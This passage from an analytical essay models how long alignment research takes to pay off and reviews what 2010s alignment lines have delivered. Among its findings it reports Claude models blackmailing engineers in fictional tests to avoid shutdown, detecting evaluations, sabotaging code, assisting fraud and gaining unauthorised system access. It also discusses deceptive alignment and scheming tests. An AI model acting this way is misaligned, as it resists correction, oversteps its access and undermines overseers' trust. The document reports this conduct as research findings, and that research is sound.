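The precision is misleading, because Apart Research chose the bell curve only as an illustration. The curve also gives a 7% chance that someone had solved alignment before 2022, when the post appeared. Removing those impossible early dates, as the calculation for 2026 does with lags under eleven years, would lower the result. Apart Research was asking about the whole alignment problem, so it used the strict standard of payoff. It used no data on how long research takes, although a commenter suggested collecting some by tracking the outcomes of old government research grants.

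*How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* makes a more pessimistic guess, that it will take fifty years from 2022 for the risk of catastrophe to fall to something like 1 in 1,000. On that guess, only one of the five arrival dates in the broad distribution, 2126, is late enough, so the chance of a full solution in time is about 20% on broad timelines. It is practically zero on short timelines.

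## How the result changes with the field used for comparison

The 71% and 46% chances depend on a lag curve with a median of 15 years, and using other fields for comparison would give other medians. The table repeats the calculation for research begun in 2015 with different medians. The spread, σ, stays at 0.8, q is 1, and the adoption margin is one year except in the last column.

| Median lag | Where a lag of about this length comes from | Broad | Short | With no margin |
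|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 years | Papers that patents cite directly, and academic research behind manufactured products | 91% | 78% | 92% and 81% |
| 15 years | The baseline, close to estimates for software | 71% | 46% | 73% and 49% |
| 24 years | Medicine, up to the first highly cited study of a treatment's benefits | 54% | 25% | 56% and 28% |
| 39 years | Energy and consumer technologies, up to widespread use | 37% | 11% | 38% and 13% |

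The first and last rows treat published averages as medians, so they probably overstate the typical lag. The 39-year figure comes from a 2015 review by the UK Energy Research Centre, and Business Standard (2017) reported it as an average over fourteen innovations. Using the 32-year median from Gross and colleagues instead would give 44% on broad timelines and 16% on short ones.

Moving from the fastest field to the slowest lowers the estimate by 54 percentage points on broad timelines and 67 on short ones. Switching from broad to short timelines lowers the baseline by 25 points, and the one-year margin lowers it by two or three. The choice of field therefore affects the timing more than any other input. Only q can matter as much, because it multiplies every figure. A q of 10% gives one eighth of the chance that a q of 80% gives.

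### Research that has not paid off by 2026

The choice of field matters much less for a line of research that has already gone eleven years without a payoff. This table starts with q at 50% for every field, then updates it to account for those eleven years.

| Median lag | q in 2026 if no payoff | In time, broad | In time, short |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 years | 22% | 15% | 5% |
| 15 years | 39% | 22% | 6% |
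| 24 years | 46% | 20% | 5% |
| 39 years | 49% | 16% | 3% |

In the fastest field, 71% of successful lines should have paid off within eleven years, so a line that hasn't is probably a failure. In the slowest field, only 6% should have, so the wait is weak evidence of failure, but there may not be enough time left for the line to pay off. Because these effects largely cancel out, the choice of field matters less for deciding whether to continue funding than for judging the original bet, where it needs careful thought. A funder who also thinks q differs between fields would get a wider range of answers.

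### Why the fastest cases matter most

A field's spread can matter as well as its median. The next table keeps the median at 24 years and varies σ. The first three result columns each use a single deadline, and the last two average over the broad and short timelines.

| σ | T = 13 years | T = 24 years | T = 37 years | Broad | Short |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 11% | 50% | 81% | 52% | 17% |
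| 0.8 | 22% | 50% | 71% | 54% | 25% |
| 1.2 | 30% | 50% | 64% | 54% | 32% |

A wider spread of lags raises the chance that research is in time when the deadline is shorter than the median lag, because only unusually fast research can meet it, and lowers that chance when the deadline is longer, because more of the research is unusually slow. The two effects almost balance on broad timelines, but on short timelines the widest spread gives nearly twice the chance of the narrowest.

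Suppose ten lines of research have lags of 5, 9, 14, 18, 22, 26, 33, 45, 60 and 90 years. The median lag is 24 years, and two lines would meet a deadline of 13 years. If the slowest line took 900 years instead of 90, the mean lag would rise from 32 years to 113, but two lines would still meet the deadline. If the third line took 12 years instead of 14, three would meet it. With a short deadline, the length of the right tail hardly matters, because once research misses the deadline, how late it is makes no difference to its usefulness.

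It would therefore help to know what share of research in each field yields benefits within ten or fifteen years, but few lag studies report this.

### Software

Alignment research mostly ends up as software, which needs no clinical trials or factories and costs almost nothing to copy. Computer science papers are also closely linked to patents. Both points seem to favour a lag close to the one in the seven-year row.

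Redwine and Riddle (1985) found a longer lag in software itself. They traced technologies that researchers had begun developing in the 1960s and 1970s, including Unix, structured programming and formal verification, which uses mathematical proof to check programs. Pfleeger (1998), in *Understanding and Improving Technology Transfer in Software Engineering*, reports that these technologies took an average of 17 years to go from a formulated concept to being ready for the wider community. The fastest took 11 years and the slowest 23.

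For software, a median lag of 17 years with a σ of 0.8 gives a 66% chance that the research pays off in time on broad timelines and 40% on short ones. But the lags for about seventeen technologies range only from 11 to 23 years, which suggests a σ of about 0.2 and changes the chances to 70% and 24%. If software really is that consistent, the comparison is discouraging on short timelines because almost nothing finishes early.

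Redwine and Riddle's interval differs from L at both ends, however. It leaves out the basic research that came before the concept, and it ends when a technology is ready to spread, which may be long after its first use. Pfleeger also notes that organisations often adopt promising methods before anyone has shown that they work. The British Ministry of Defence, for instance, insisted on formal methods for safety-critical software when there was little evidence of their benefits. An AI company worried about safety might adopt a piece of alignment theory just as early.

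The human-computer interaction papers in *Breaking Out of the Ivory Tower* had shorter lags. The lognormal fitted to those lags gives a 91% chance that the research pays off in time on broad timelines and a 75% chance on short ones. If the work before publication takes another five years, the chances fall to 80% and 46%.

The median lag also rose from about five years in 1989 to between ten and fifteen in 2014. Even the age of the newest paper cited by a patent rose, from less than five years to around ten by 2011. This is discouraging for short deadlines, because meeting them depends on the quickest routes from research to use.

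Patent citation rates also vary widely within computing. Patents cited 25% of papers from the leading computer vision conferences but only 5% of those from two of the main AI conferences. Within human-computer interaction, patents were especially likely to cite papers on new ways of controlling devices, but not papers on theory. Foundational alignment research has more in common with the theory than with the work on controlling devices.

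### Mathematics

Because agent foundations consists largely of definitions and proofs, mathematics may be a better match than software. *Linking Science and Industry* (2025) compared six disciplines and found that patents were least likely to cite mathematics, followed by physics, biochemistry, engineering, pharmacology and genetics.

The indirect links are more encouraging. *The Surprisingly Short Journey from Ivory Tower to Patent Office* (Ramberg, 2017) summarises a citation study by Ahmadpoor and Jones, which found that 80% of papers with at least one citation could be linked to a later patent, usually within twenty years. Patents seldom cited mathematics directly, but it had substantial indirect links to them.

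Papers six citation links from a patent have a mean delay of 19.62 years. If σ is 0.8, that corresponds to a median of about 14 years, which is close to the baseline, so being far from patents doesn't necessarily imply an extreme lag. If mathematics follows the same pattern, its distance from applications may be a better reason to lower q than to lengthen the lag, because a chain of six citations is weak evidence that anyone used the original theorem.

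Patents are also a poor measure of how mathematics gets used, because nobody can patent an abstract theorem, and a company can use one without citing it. Pure mathematicians often choose problems because they find them interesting, whereas MIRI's researchers chose theirs because they thought the developers of advanced AI would need the answers. That might make alignment theory faster to apply, but much of MIRI's agenda still lacked the precise problems that mathematicians usually start with.

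### Medicine and energy

Medicine has some of the most detailed records of research lags, and its researchers, like alignment researchers, have good reason to check an idea before relying on it. Clinical trials account for part of medicine's 24-year median lag, but the wait for a licence does not, because the measured interval ends with a highly cited study.

A better reason to doubt the 24-year figure is that it includes treatments that didn't hold up. The median for those that did is about 17 years, which gives the same 66% and 40% as the first calculation for software. Even 17 years may be too long for alignment, since an AI company can try some ideas much sooner than doctors can.

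The 39-year figure for energy and consumer technologies is a poor guide to payoff in the lenient sense. It measures the time to widespread use, which requires factories and customers for a new power station or car, whereas an alignment result could pay off if a single company used it. Gross and colleagues found a median of 18 years from invention to market, which is a closer match and gives chances of 64% and 37%. The longer lag becomes more relevant if every leading developer has to adopt a result before it can make transformative AI safe.

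How disruptive a technology is also matters. In the UK Energy Research Centre's review, innovations that replaced a product took 29 years on average, while those aimed at new markets took 42, according to Business Standard. Gross and colleagues describe an argument by Grubler and others that helps explain the difference. Fast transitions tend to substitute one technology for another or offer buyers obvious benefits. Slow ones may require changes to several technologies and institutions at once, for benefits that are mostly social or far in the future.

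Alignment research could fall into either group. A better test for deception could replace an older one within weeks. But if a theory implied that companies should build a quite different kind of AI, they would have to abandon systems that already make money to follow it, and much of the benefit would go to other people.

### How long new ideas take to mature

Medicine and mathematics were old fields when researchers measured these lags, and alignment is a new one. The psychologist Geoffrey Miller has argued that demanding new fields usually need at least 30 to 40 years to mature. He says the founders' ideas are so compelling that talented young researchers spend their time adding details to them, and that it often takes 20 to 30 years for a younger generation to produce serious criticism or find common ground between rival founders. Miller thought alignment was 10 to 15 years old and had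 at least another 25 to 35 to go, although subtracting that age from his 30 to 40 years gives 15 to 30.

He was responding to Soares, who had noticed that alignment researchers don't speed each other up much, because each capable newcomer tends to start a new research direction. In Soares's deliberately crude example, every direction would succeed, but only after 30 years of study, so recruiting more people to start new directions wouldn't make the first success come any sooner.

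A median lag of 35 years, the middle of Miller's range, gives the research a 40% chance of paying off in time on broad timelines and 14% on short ones. But he based his estimate on his impression of several fields, not on measurements, and a field can be useful long before it matures. Physicists still disagree about how to interpret quantum mechanics a century after its discovery, but it helped engineers build the transistor after little more than twenty years.

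Soares also acknowledged that real research directions take different lengths of time, which makes it more useful to have several. On a curve with a 35-year median, a direction that will eventually pay off has a 7% chance of doing so within eleven years. With six independent directions of this kind, the chance that at least one does is 37%.

The roboticist Rodney Brooks is more optimistic about the typical case. His *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment* estimates that new research ideas take ten to twenty years to reach a solid laboratory demonstration, which fits the baseline median of 15 years. Some ideas take much longer, and he counts sixty years for neural networks. The first computational models of neurons appeared in 1943, the kind that became standard appeared in 1960, and neural networks took over image labelling in 2012.

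Brooks also describes a "gold rush" after an idea starts working, when major improvements arrive every six months or so. People who see only that phase could easily think AI research is always fast. Much of the alignment theory of the 2010s had not reached that phase, so the speed at which companies now improve their models is a poor guide to the theory's research lag.

His ten to twenty years end with a demonstration, so the time to first use should be longer, though perhaps not by much if the company that demonstrates an idea also builds frontier systems. Brooks says software then takes another twenty years or more to spread. Linux began in 1991, and Microsoft adopted it in 2012. As with energy, though, that delay is for adoption across an economy. The National Academies' *Continuing Innovation in Information Technology* also describes incubation periods of years and even decades, but they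 end when an industry's annual revenue exceeds $1 billion.

Muehlhauser drew a more hopeful lesson from the slow progress of theory. He collected discoveries that seemed to come much later than they could have. Around 1800, philosophers already had the tools to study how to act under moral uncertainty, but they did not discuss it seriously until 1989. The statistician I. J. Good described the intelligence explosion in 1959, and by Muehlhauser's account no professional philosopher analysed the idea until 2010. A method of assigning probabilities to mathematical statements, including statements about those same probabilities, appeared in 2013 but built on ideas from the 1940s.

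Muehlhauser thought that unnecessary delays like these were common, partly because theoretical progress often brings little personal reward. If so, historical lags may exaggerate how long theory takes when a determined group works on it. Steinhardt disagreed, because someone had already explored almost every promising idea he had come up with, and his progress usually came from combining tools that few people in his field knew. Discoveries also look easier in hindsight. Bell's theorem, a central result in quantum physics, needs only first-year university mathematics, but nobody found it until about thirty years after a 1935 paper by Einstein and two colleagues raised the question.

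Muehlhauser chose his examples because they were late, so they can't show how common such delays are. They also stop at the discovery, so they leave out the time needed to use it. They are a reason to think the early part of L could be shorter for alignment than it was for older theories, but they don't show by how much.

### Combining several fields

Since none of these fields is a perfect match, it makes sense to use several. Give each field a weight, wᵢ, for how likely it is to be the right guide, with the weights adding up to one. The combined lag curve is

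F(t) = Σ wᵢ × Fᵢ(t)

where Fᵢ is the curve for field i. The on-time probability is then the weighted average of the probabilities for the separate fields.

Suppose someone gives a weight of 20% to the seven-year median, 40% to the baseline, 25% to medicine and 15% to energy and consumer technologies. The results are:

- **Broad:** 0.20 × 0.91 + 0.40 × 0.71 + 0.25 × 0.54 + 0.15 × 0.37 = 0.66
- **Short:** 0.20 × 0.78 + 0.40 × 0.46 + 0.25 × 0.25 + 0.15 × 0.11 = 0.42

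Averaging the medians first would be a mistake because it hides the chance that alignment resembles the fastest field. That field has a fifth of the weight in the mixture but accounts for more than a third of the on-time probability on short timelines. The weighted average of the four medians is 19.25 years, and a single curve with that median gives an on-time probability of 62% on broad timelines and only 34% on short ones.

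The weights are a judgement. Someone who finds Miller more convincing might use 5%, 25%, 35% and 35%, which gives 54% and 28%. No published study shows which set is better. Even within health research, Morris and colleagues found few comparable studies and concluded that existing knowledge of lags was of limited use in managing research. Comparing fields is harder still. Because the studies end at different points, choosing between medicine and energy is partly a choice about what counts as a payoff.

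Evidence from alignment can change the weights. If a line of research is certain to pay off eventually but has not done so after eleven years, the first set of weights should shift towards the slower fields. The weight on the seven-year median falls from 20% to 9%, and the weight on the 39-year median rises from 15% to 21%.

Different kinds of alignment research may also need different weights on the comparison fields. Software is a reasonable guide for a test that engineers can run on an existing model, while a new theory of rational choice may need much more weight on mathematics and on the slow maturation of new fields. Using the same lag for both would probably make the forecast too pessimistic about the test or too optimistic about the theory.

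## What alignment research begun in the 2010s has delivered so far

If all the research lines begun in 2015 eventually pay off, about a third should have done so by 2026 on the baseline curve. Alignment research from the 2010s now has enough of a track record for a rough comparison with that curve. For each of six prominent lines, the table uses an early paper or report as the starting date and lists the first clear public evidence that a company used the results to build or check a frontier system.

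| Line of research | Start | First documented use | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI's agent foundations agenda | 2014 | None | More than 12 years |
| Logical induction | 2016 | None | More than 10 years |
| Learning from human preferences | 2017 | OpenAI's InstructGPT models, 2022 | 5 years |
| Interpretability of neural networks | 2017 | Audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release, 2025 | 8 years |
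| Debate | 2018 | None | More than 8 years |
| Amplification | 2018 | None | More than 8 years |

Two of the six have paid off in the lenient sense. Companies keep much of their training secret, so "none" means only that there seems to be no public record of use. None of the six meets the strict standard, because nobody has shown that these methods, alone or together, would make transformative AI safe.

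### The two lines that companies have used

Some goals are easy to recognise but hard to write down as a formula. In June 2017, Paul Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind published a way to teach such goals, using a simulated robot that had to learn a backflip. People watched pairs of short clips and picked the better one. A neural network learned to give each clip a score, R, that predicted their choices:

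chance that a person prefers clip A to clip B = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(R(B) − R(A)))

If clip A scores 3 and clip B scores 2, the predicted chance that a person prefers A is 73%. The robot then practised to raise its score, while people judged more clips and the scoring network improved. The robot learned the backflip from about 900 comparisons.

OpenAI later used the method on language models, with people comparing written answers instead of clips. In January 2022 it made the resulting InstructGPT models the default for developers using its service. Anthropic's researchers published their own version that year. According to the RLHF Book's *An Introduction to Character Training*, they trained for helpfulness and harmlessness but not explicitly for honesty, because they thought other techniques might teach honesty better.

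The method is limited as a solution to alignment because people can only reward what they can judge, so a wrong answer that looks right gets a high score. The method also helped turn language models into popular products, and some alignment researchers worry that this sped up AI development. If so, it left less time for all other alignment research to pay off.

Interpretability researchers study the numbers inside a neural network to work out what it is computing. In November 2017, Chris Olah and colleagues at Google published images showing what individual parts of a vision network respond to. In 2021, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues began similar work on transformers, the networks behind modern language models, in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. They studied models with at most two layers, whereas GPT-3, a leading model at the time, had 96.

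By September 2025, Anthropic's researchers were examining the internals of Claude Sonnet 4.5 as part of their safety checks before its release. Their audit of a later model, Claude Opus 4.6, used a newer technique described by Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. It works like this:

1. Take the numbers inside the model at one point in its processing.
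2. Have a copy of the model describe them in ordinary language.
3. Have another copy try to reconstruct the numbers from the description alone.
4. Train both copies to make the reconstruction more accurate, so that the description has to carry real information.

With these descriptions, the auditors found cases in which Claude had apparently detected that it was being tested, though its output did not mention this. Good behaviour in a test is weaker evidence of safety if the model detects the test.

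Anthropic's team had originally hoped for much more than this. It wanted to understand neural networks completely, by breaking them into parts and explaining how the parts interact. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) describes the team's substantial shift over the previous year towards work likely to help with safety immediately or within six to eighteen months. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Smith and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar change at Google DeepMind. Interpretability has had its first use, but two of its leading teams have moved away from the goal that would have brought it closest to the strict standard.

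### The four lines without a clear use

MIRI's 2014 agenda concerned idealised agents with explicit goals. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) notes that the agenda's research directions did not cover AI that serves several parties at once or the modelling of human thought. Frontier models turned out to learn mostly from human writing, and they serve millions of people, which may partly explain why engineers have found little use for the agenda's mathematics.

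One of MIRI's ideas has arguably reached current AI models anyway. Anthropic trains Claude on a constitution that describes how Claude should behave and why, including that it should not undermine legitimate human efforts to correct it or shut it down. MIRI's researchers called this property corrigibility and tried to define it formally, but that problem remains unsolved. Anthropic teaches the property with documents and examples, so it has adopted MIRI's aim without quite using a result of MIRI's research.

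Logical induction, which Scott Garrabrant and colleagues at MIRI published in September 2016, is a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or refuted them. It treats the probabilities as prices in a betting market, set so that no trader with a reasonably fast strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. For a digit of pi that nobody has had time to compute, for instance, it learns to give each of the ten possible values a probability of about 10%. The method was a real advance on a problem in the 2014 agenda. In Muehlhauser's terms, it turned philosophy into mathematics but not into engineering, because the algorithm is far too slow to run in practice.

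Debate and amplification both address the problem that people can't give good feedback on work they don't understand. In debate, which Geoffrey Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed in May 2018, two AIs argue opposite sides and a person decides who won. The hope is that a flaw is easier to see once an opponent has pointed it out. In a mathematical model of debate with perfect play on both sides, a judge who can only do quick checks could settle any question in PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with a reasonable amount of memory but perhaps an enormous amount of time. A single adviser could convince the same judge only about problems whose answers are quick to check.

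Their experiment was much more modest. A judge network had to identify a handwritten digit from six pixels. The judge was right 59% of the time when the pixels were chosen at random and 89% of the time when two debaters chose them.

In amplification, a person answers a hard question by splitting it into easier ones and giving those to copies of an AI. The AI then learns to produce the combined answer by itself, and the process repeats with harder questions. Christiano and two colleagues tested this on five simple algorithmic problems in October 2018. Anthropic's Constitutional AI, published in December 2022, is a related method that also uses AI to extend human supervision, but it doesn't break questions into parts. A model criticises and revises its own answers using written principles, and the revised answers become training data.

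### How the count depends on the choices behind it

The six lines are slightly younger on average than research begun in 2015. If all six will eventually pay off, the baseline predicts that 28% of them, or 1.7, would have done so by now. Two have, after lags of five and eight years. Those lags also look ordinary, since the baseline median is 6.6 years for lines that pay off within ten years.

That agreement depends heavily on the starting dates. *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2016) cites a paper from the 2000 machine-learning conference on inferring goals from behaviour, a precursor to learning from human preferences. Counting from that precursor raises the lag for learning from human preferences from 5 years to 22. The 2016 paper also cites a 2014 MIRI report on reasoning under logical uncertainty, and counting from that report would add two years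 to the lag for logical induction. Interpretability's lag would be 12 years if counted from 2013, when vision researchers were already visualising what networks had learned, or 4 years if counted from the first interpretability work on transformers in 2021. With the 2021 date, interpretability would no longer count as research begun in the 2010s.

MIRI dates its focus on alignment to about 2003 and its focus on agent foundations to 2013. If we count from 2003 instead of 2014, the wait so far is 23 years instead of 12, and someone who began with a q of 50% should lower it to 23% instead of 38%. If we use the earlier dates for all four of these lines, the baseline predicts 2.7 payoffs, so the two successes look a little disappointing.

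The choice of lines matters just as much:

| What to count | Lines | Paid off |
|---|---|---|
| The six lines in the first table | 6 | 2 (33%) |
| The same six, accepting Constitutional AI as amplification and Claude's constitution as a use of agent foundations | 6 | 4 (67%) |
| The first six plus research on deceptive alignment | 7 | 3 (43%) |
| Only the four lines that consist mainly of theory | 4 | 0 |

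Research on deceptive alignment began in June 2019, when Evan Hubinger and colleagues, some of them at MIRI, argued that training could produce a model that has its own goals and behaves well only to avoid being changed. In 2024 Apollo Research tested OpenAI's o1 models for this kind of scheming before OpenAI released them. That would be a five-year lag for an almost purely conceptual idea, although the testers took a hypothesis from the theory, not a method.

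The last row follows the definition of foundational work most closely. Learning from human preferences is mainly a training technique, and interpretability has been mostly experimental. Without these two lines of work, there is no clear payoff.

### Why six lines cannot settle q

The full list seems to be good evidence against a very low q. With the baseline lag curve, two payoffs in six are about fifteen times as likely if q is 50% as if it is 10%. But the four theoretical lines alone slightly favour 10%, since they are 1.6 times as likely to have produced no payoffs if q is 10% as if it is 50%. These lines are young, so even if q were 100%, there would be a 26% chance that none had paid off yet.

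The larger estimate also assumes that whoever picked the six lines of research didn't know how they had turned out. But learning from human preferences belongs on any such list today partly because companies use it.

A fairer sample could come from the *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) and the research agendas that *ARCHES* describes, which predate both payoffs in the first table. Someone could list every proposal in them, decide what counts as a use, and then search for uses without favouring well-known proposals. The sample would still be small and its proposals closely connected. For instance, Christiano and Amodei worked on learning from preferences, debate and amplification, so those three are hardly independent.

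### MIRI's decision to change course

MIRI, the organisation behind the most theoretical of these lines of research, judged in January 2024 that alignment research was very unlikely to progress quickly enough to prevent human extinction (*MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update*). It made policy and public communication its priorities and sought an international agreement to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI.

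MIRI withdrew from agent foundations research gradually. In 2017 it moved its main effort to more engineering-heavy research. In December 2020 Soares wrote that this newer push had "largely failed", because neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main focus. The agent foundations team continued at the same size, but MIRI did not try to expand it. In June 2024 MIRI (2024) announced that the team, including Garrabrant, would leave and continue as independent researchers. Soares and Yudkowsky increasingly doubted that such work would yield significant results in time. MIRI considered giving the team a new focus or hosting it as a separately funded group, but decided against both. In a later update, MIRI (2024) wrote that alignment research, its own and other people's, had gone "far too slowly to prevent disaster".

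AI timelines alone don't explain this pessimism. In an autumn 2023 poll that most of MIRI's researchers answered, the median forecast for AGI was nine years away, or about 2032. Under the baseline, with a deadline one year before that median, a research line that began in 2014 and hadn't paid off after nine years would have a 41% chance of paying off in time, assuming it ever pays off. MIRI was far more pessimistic because it used the strict standard and thought the whole field had made little progress compared with what was needed. That amounts to a very low q, a very long lag or both.

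People inside and outside MIRI disagreed with the decision. Lisa Thiergart, a MIRI employee, added a dissent to the January update. She thought research was MIRI's greater strength in the medium to long term and suggested using its experience in agent foundations to build theoretical frameworks that could support regulation.

One commenter on the update challenged the evidence for a low q. The commenter estimated that perhaps ten to twenty people had ever formed original lines of attack on alignment, and said that many of them shared the same background assumptions. In the late 1800s, physicists spent decades looking for the ether, the medium they thought light travelled through, because they all assumed that absolute rest existed. Progress looked impossible until Einstein dropped that assumption. This is a good argument against treating a few related failures as proof that nothing will work,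 but a weaker reason to expect success before a deadline, since nobody could have predicted when Einstein's breakthrough would come. Another critic thought MIRI had once been overconfident about solving alignment quickly and was probably now overconfident about how hard it was.

MIRI (2024) wanted to halt AI development, and a halt is most useful if people use the extra time. In comments on the June newsletter, one reader therefore asked why MIRI would not at least host research that it thought humanity needed to complete. A MIRI employee replied that its leaders did not have enough hope in agent foundations in particular. The employee still considered the team a net benefit and expected MIRI to sponsor other alignment research. Another reader first saw the split as a serious mistake but later decided that the team would be healthier in an organisation that believed in its work. No such organisation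 had taken the team in. A new network applied for funding on behalf of several former members and received relatively little.

A MIRI employee has since defended the agent foundations team as a clear success, arguing that many of its ideas became basic to how people discuss agency in AI. The claim has some merit, since corrigibility and deceptive alignment have become ordinary topics at AI companies, and people who learned to think about them from this literature now design safety tests. But this influence is hard to date, and an employee is not a neutral judge of it. A single lag for the whole agenda is also somewhat artificial, because its vocabulary spread within a few years while its theorems remain unused.

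### How well alignment training works in 2026

Learning from human preferences has contributed more to modern alignment training than any other line of research, so the results of that training are a fair test of how useful the research has been. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, investigated why Anthropic's Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed engineers in fictional scenarios to avoid being shut down. They concluded that the safety training had a gap because it consisted mostly of human-preference data from ordinary chats, which had been enough for chatbots but not for agents that use tools and act on their own.

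Kutasov and colleagues first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of an AI behaving well in similar dilemmas, but misbehaviour across three kinds of test fell only from 22% to 15%. Choosing the examples with a preference model, the descendant of the 2017 scoring network, worked even less well. They think the preference model was poor at evaluating these situations. When the examples also included good ethical reasoning, the rate fell to about 3%, and with nearly three times as much data it fell to about 1%.

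The researchers achieved the same improvement with a dataset 28 times smaller, in which the user faces the dilemma and Claude gives advice. Training on this advice also carried over better to new situations. Training directly on the dilemmas had improved test scores but not results on separate audits, which is dangerous because it can hide a problem without removing it. Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution before it was used for training, a step that resembles the scalable supervision theorists wanted in 2018. Skipping that step left the misbehaviour rate at 19%.

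Training on documents about the constitution and on stories about admirable AIs helped too, cutting the blackmail rate in one experiment from 65% to 19%. The benefits lasted through later reinforcement learning. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) found that such documents can change what a model learns from later training. Two models with identical later training can adopt different values if they were first trained on different descriptions of how they should behave.

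These results are encouraging. Anthropic published its study of the blackmail problem in 2025 and was using the new methods by the time it trained Claude Opus 4.5 later that year. The lag was only months, but this was work that adjusts particular models, not theory. Kutasov and colleagues also say that they can't rule out dangerous behaviour that their tests miss, and that aligning superintelligent AI remains unsolved.

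In December 2026 Lindsey was less optimistic, writing that alignment training "often generalizes poorly". Efforts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with the May results, which showed that some methods generalise well but the most obvious one does not. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, also reduced ten known problems, including deception, and the improvements carried over to held-out tests. However, they chose problems that researchers could already measure, and the remaining worry is mostly about problems that nobody has thought to measure.

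Models outside these experiments still misbehaved. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes et al., 2026) documented four more kinds of failure in frontier models acting as agents, including sabotaging code and assisting fraud. Claude models also gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during security tests, while running without their usual cyber safeguards and, in some cases, with unintended internet access. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes these incidents to poor operational security and to two alignment problems: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task.

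In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (evhub, 2025), Hubinger, now at Anthropic, considers current models pretty well aligned but is still very worried about future ones. Both views are reasonable. Human feedback and its successors have made today's models much better behaved, but these methods depend on people, or AI that people trust, recognising good behaviour. The theorists of the 2010s were mainly concerned with systems whose good behaviour neither could recognise, and the central problems they raised about those systems are still open.

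## How AI-accelerated research changes the calculation

The lags in the earlier sections come from research by humans, most of it done before AI could do much of the work. By late 2026 AI had proved long-open conjectures in mathematics and theoretical computer science, and it was helping to build its own successors. If that continues, research will tend to be faster if the deadline is early and closer to its historical pace if the deadline is late. The calculations so far miss this correlation because they treat the lag and the deadline as independent.

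Research lags would depend partly on AI timelines even if AI did none of the research. MIRI's theorists expected part of their work to wait for practical systems, which arrive sooner if AI progresses quickly. But short timelines can slow research if people who expect them abandon it, as MIRI's leaders did.

### Letting the lag and the deadline move together

The simplest correction adds a correlation, ρ, between the logarithms of L and T. At ρ = 0 they are independent, and at ρ = 1 they move in lockstep. The formula for two lognormals becomes

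on-time probability = q × Φ((ln mT − ln mL) ÷ √(σL² + σT² − 2ρσLσT))

For the view from 2015, suppose ρ is 0.5:

1. The new term is 2 × 0.5 × 0.8 × 1.0 = 0.80.
2. Subtracting it from 1.64 leaves 0.84, which has a square root of 0.917.
3. Dividing 1.099 by 0.917 gives 1.199, and Φ(1.199) is about 0.88.

The chance that successful research is in time rises from 80% to 88% because short lags now tend to go with short deadlines, although the overall distributions of lags and deadlines stay the same. If T is 13 years, the median lag is about nine years instead of 15, and the chance of being in time is 70% instead of 43%. If T is 110 years, the median lag rises to 21 years, which does little harm with so much time available.

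Correlation between lag and deadline can also lower the chance that research pays off in time. With a median lag of 24 years and a median deadline of 12, the same ρ lowers that chance from 29% to 22%. Research that is typically late can succeed only if its lag is unusually short relative to the deadline, and correlation makes this rarer.

The value of 0.5 is a guess. A single correlation also can't show when research speeds up, which matters if AI becomes very useful only in the last few years before the deadline.

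### Counting effective research years

Another approach is to measure research time in effective years, where one effective year is as much progress as people would make in a year at the historical pace. If research runs at speed s(t) in year t, the number of effective years before the deadline is

E = Σ s(t), summed over the years from the start to T

and the on-time probability for that deadline is q × F(E).

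With a deadline of 13 years and the baseline median lag of 15 years, the probability that research pays off in time, F(13), is 0.43 at the historical pace. If research runs five times faster in the last two years, the effective research time E is 11 + 2 × 5 = 21 years, and the probability rises to F(21), about 0.66.

That assumes AI speeds up every part of the work. If it speeds up only a fraction p, by a factor of s, the overall speed is

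1 ÷ ((1 − p) + p ÷ s)

If AI does half of the research work (p = 0.5) five times faster (s = 5), research overall runs only 1.67 times faster. The last two years then count as 3.3, which brings the total to 14.3 effective years and the chance to about 48%. Even if AI did its half instantly, research overall would only be twice as fast, and the chance would rise to just 50%.

Kwa, a researcher at METR, makes the same point about programming. If coding takes half of a researcher's time and the other work cannot be sped up or replaced by more code, faster coding can at most double output. In a looser model, extra code partly makes up for the slow tasks, for instance by letting researchers test more ideas. An eightfold increase in code then multiplies research output by √8, or about 2.8. But AI may write longer code for the same purpose, or code that is barely worth having, so the true gain could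 be smaller. Kwa notes that others at METR disagree with his modelling assumptions and conclusion.

The next table applies the fivefold speed-up to the broad and short timelines, again for research begun in 2015 with a one-year margin. The speed-up covers the last two years before each deadline but can't begin before 2026.

| Research speed before the deadline | Broad | Short | Broad, if no payoff by 2026 | Short, if no payoff by 2026 |
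|---|---|---|---|---|
| Historical pace | 71% | 46% | 55% | 16% |
| Five times faster for half the work | 73% | 47% | 59% | 19% |
| Five times faster for all the work | 82% | 55% | 73% | 31% |

These figures assume that q is 1. If q was 50% in 2015, a research line that has not paid off by 2026 has a 22% chance of paying off in time on broad timelines and a 6% chance on short ones. These chances rise to 29% and 12% if AI speeds up all the work, but only to 23% and 8% if half the work stays slow.

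On short timelines, a full speed-up nearly doubles the chance that unfinished research pays off in time, but that chance is low to begin with. In two of the five short-timeline cases, the deadline falls in 2026, too soon for AI to help. Faster engineering could also shorten the adoption margin, though removing the margin entirely changed the earlier results by only a few points.

### Soares's serial years

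People have long debated how much of alignment research can be sped up. Soares described a toy model in which aligning an AGI takes 1,000 person-years, 900 of which can be split into five-year chunks that different people can work on at the same time. In principle, 180 people could finish those chunks in five years. Soares thought it more realistic that 1,800 people would take ten years, with a tenth of them doing the job correctly half the time.

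The other 100 person-years form four chunks, each of which takes 25 years of serial work however many people help. If AGI is 26 years away, there is just enough time. If someone brings AGI forward by two years, these chunks can't be finished in time, even if the remaining 900 person-years of work are complete.

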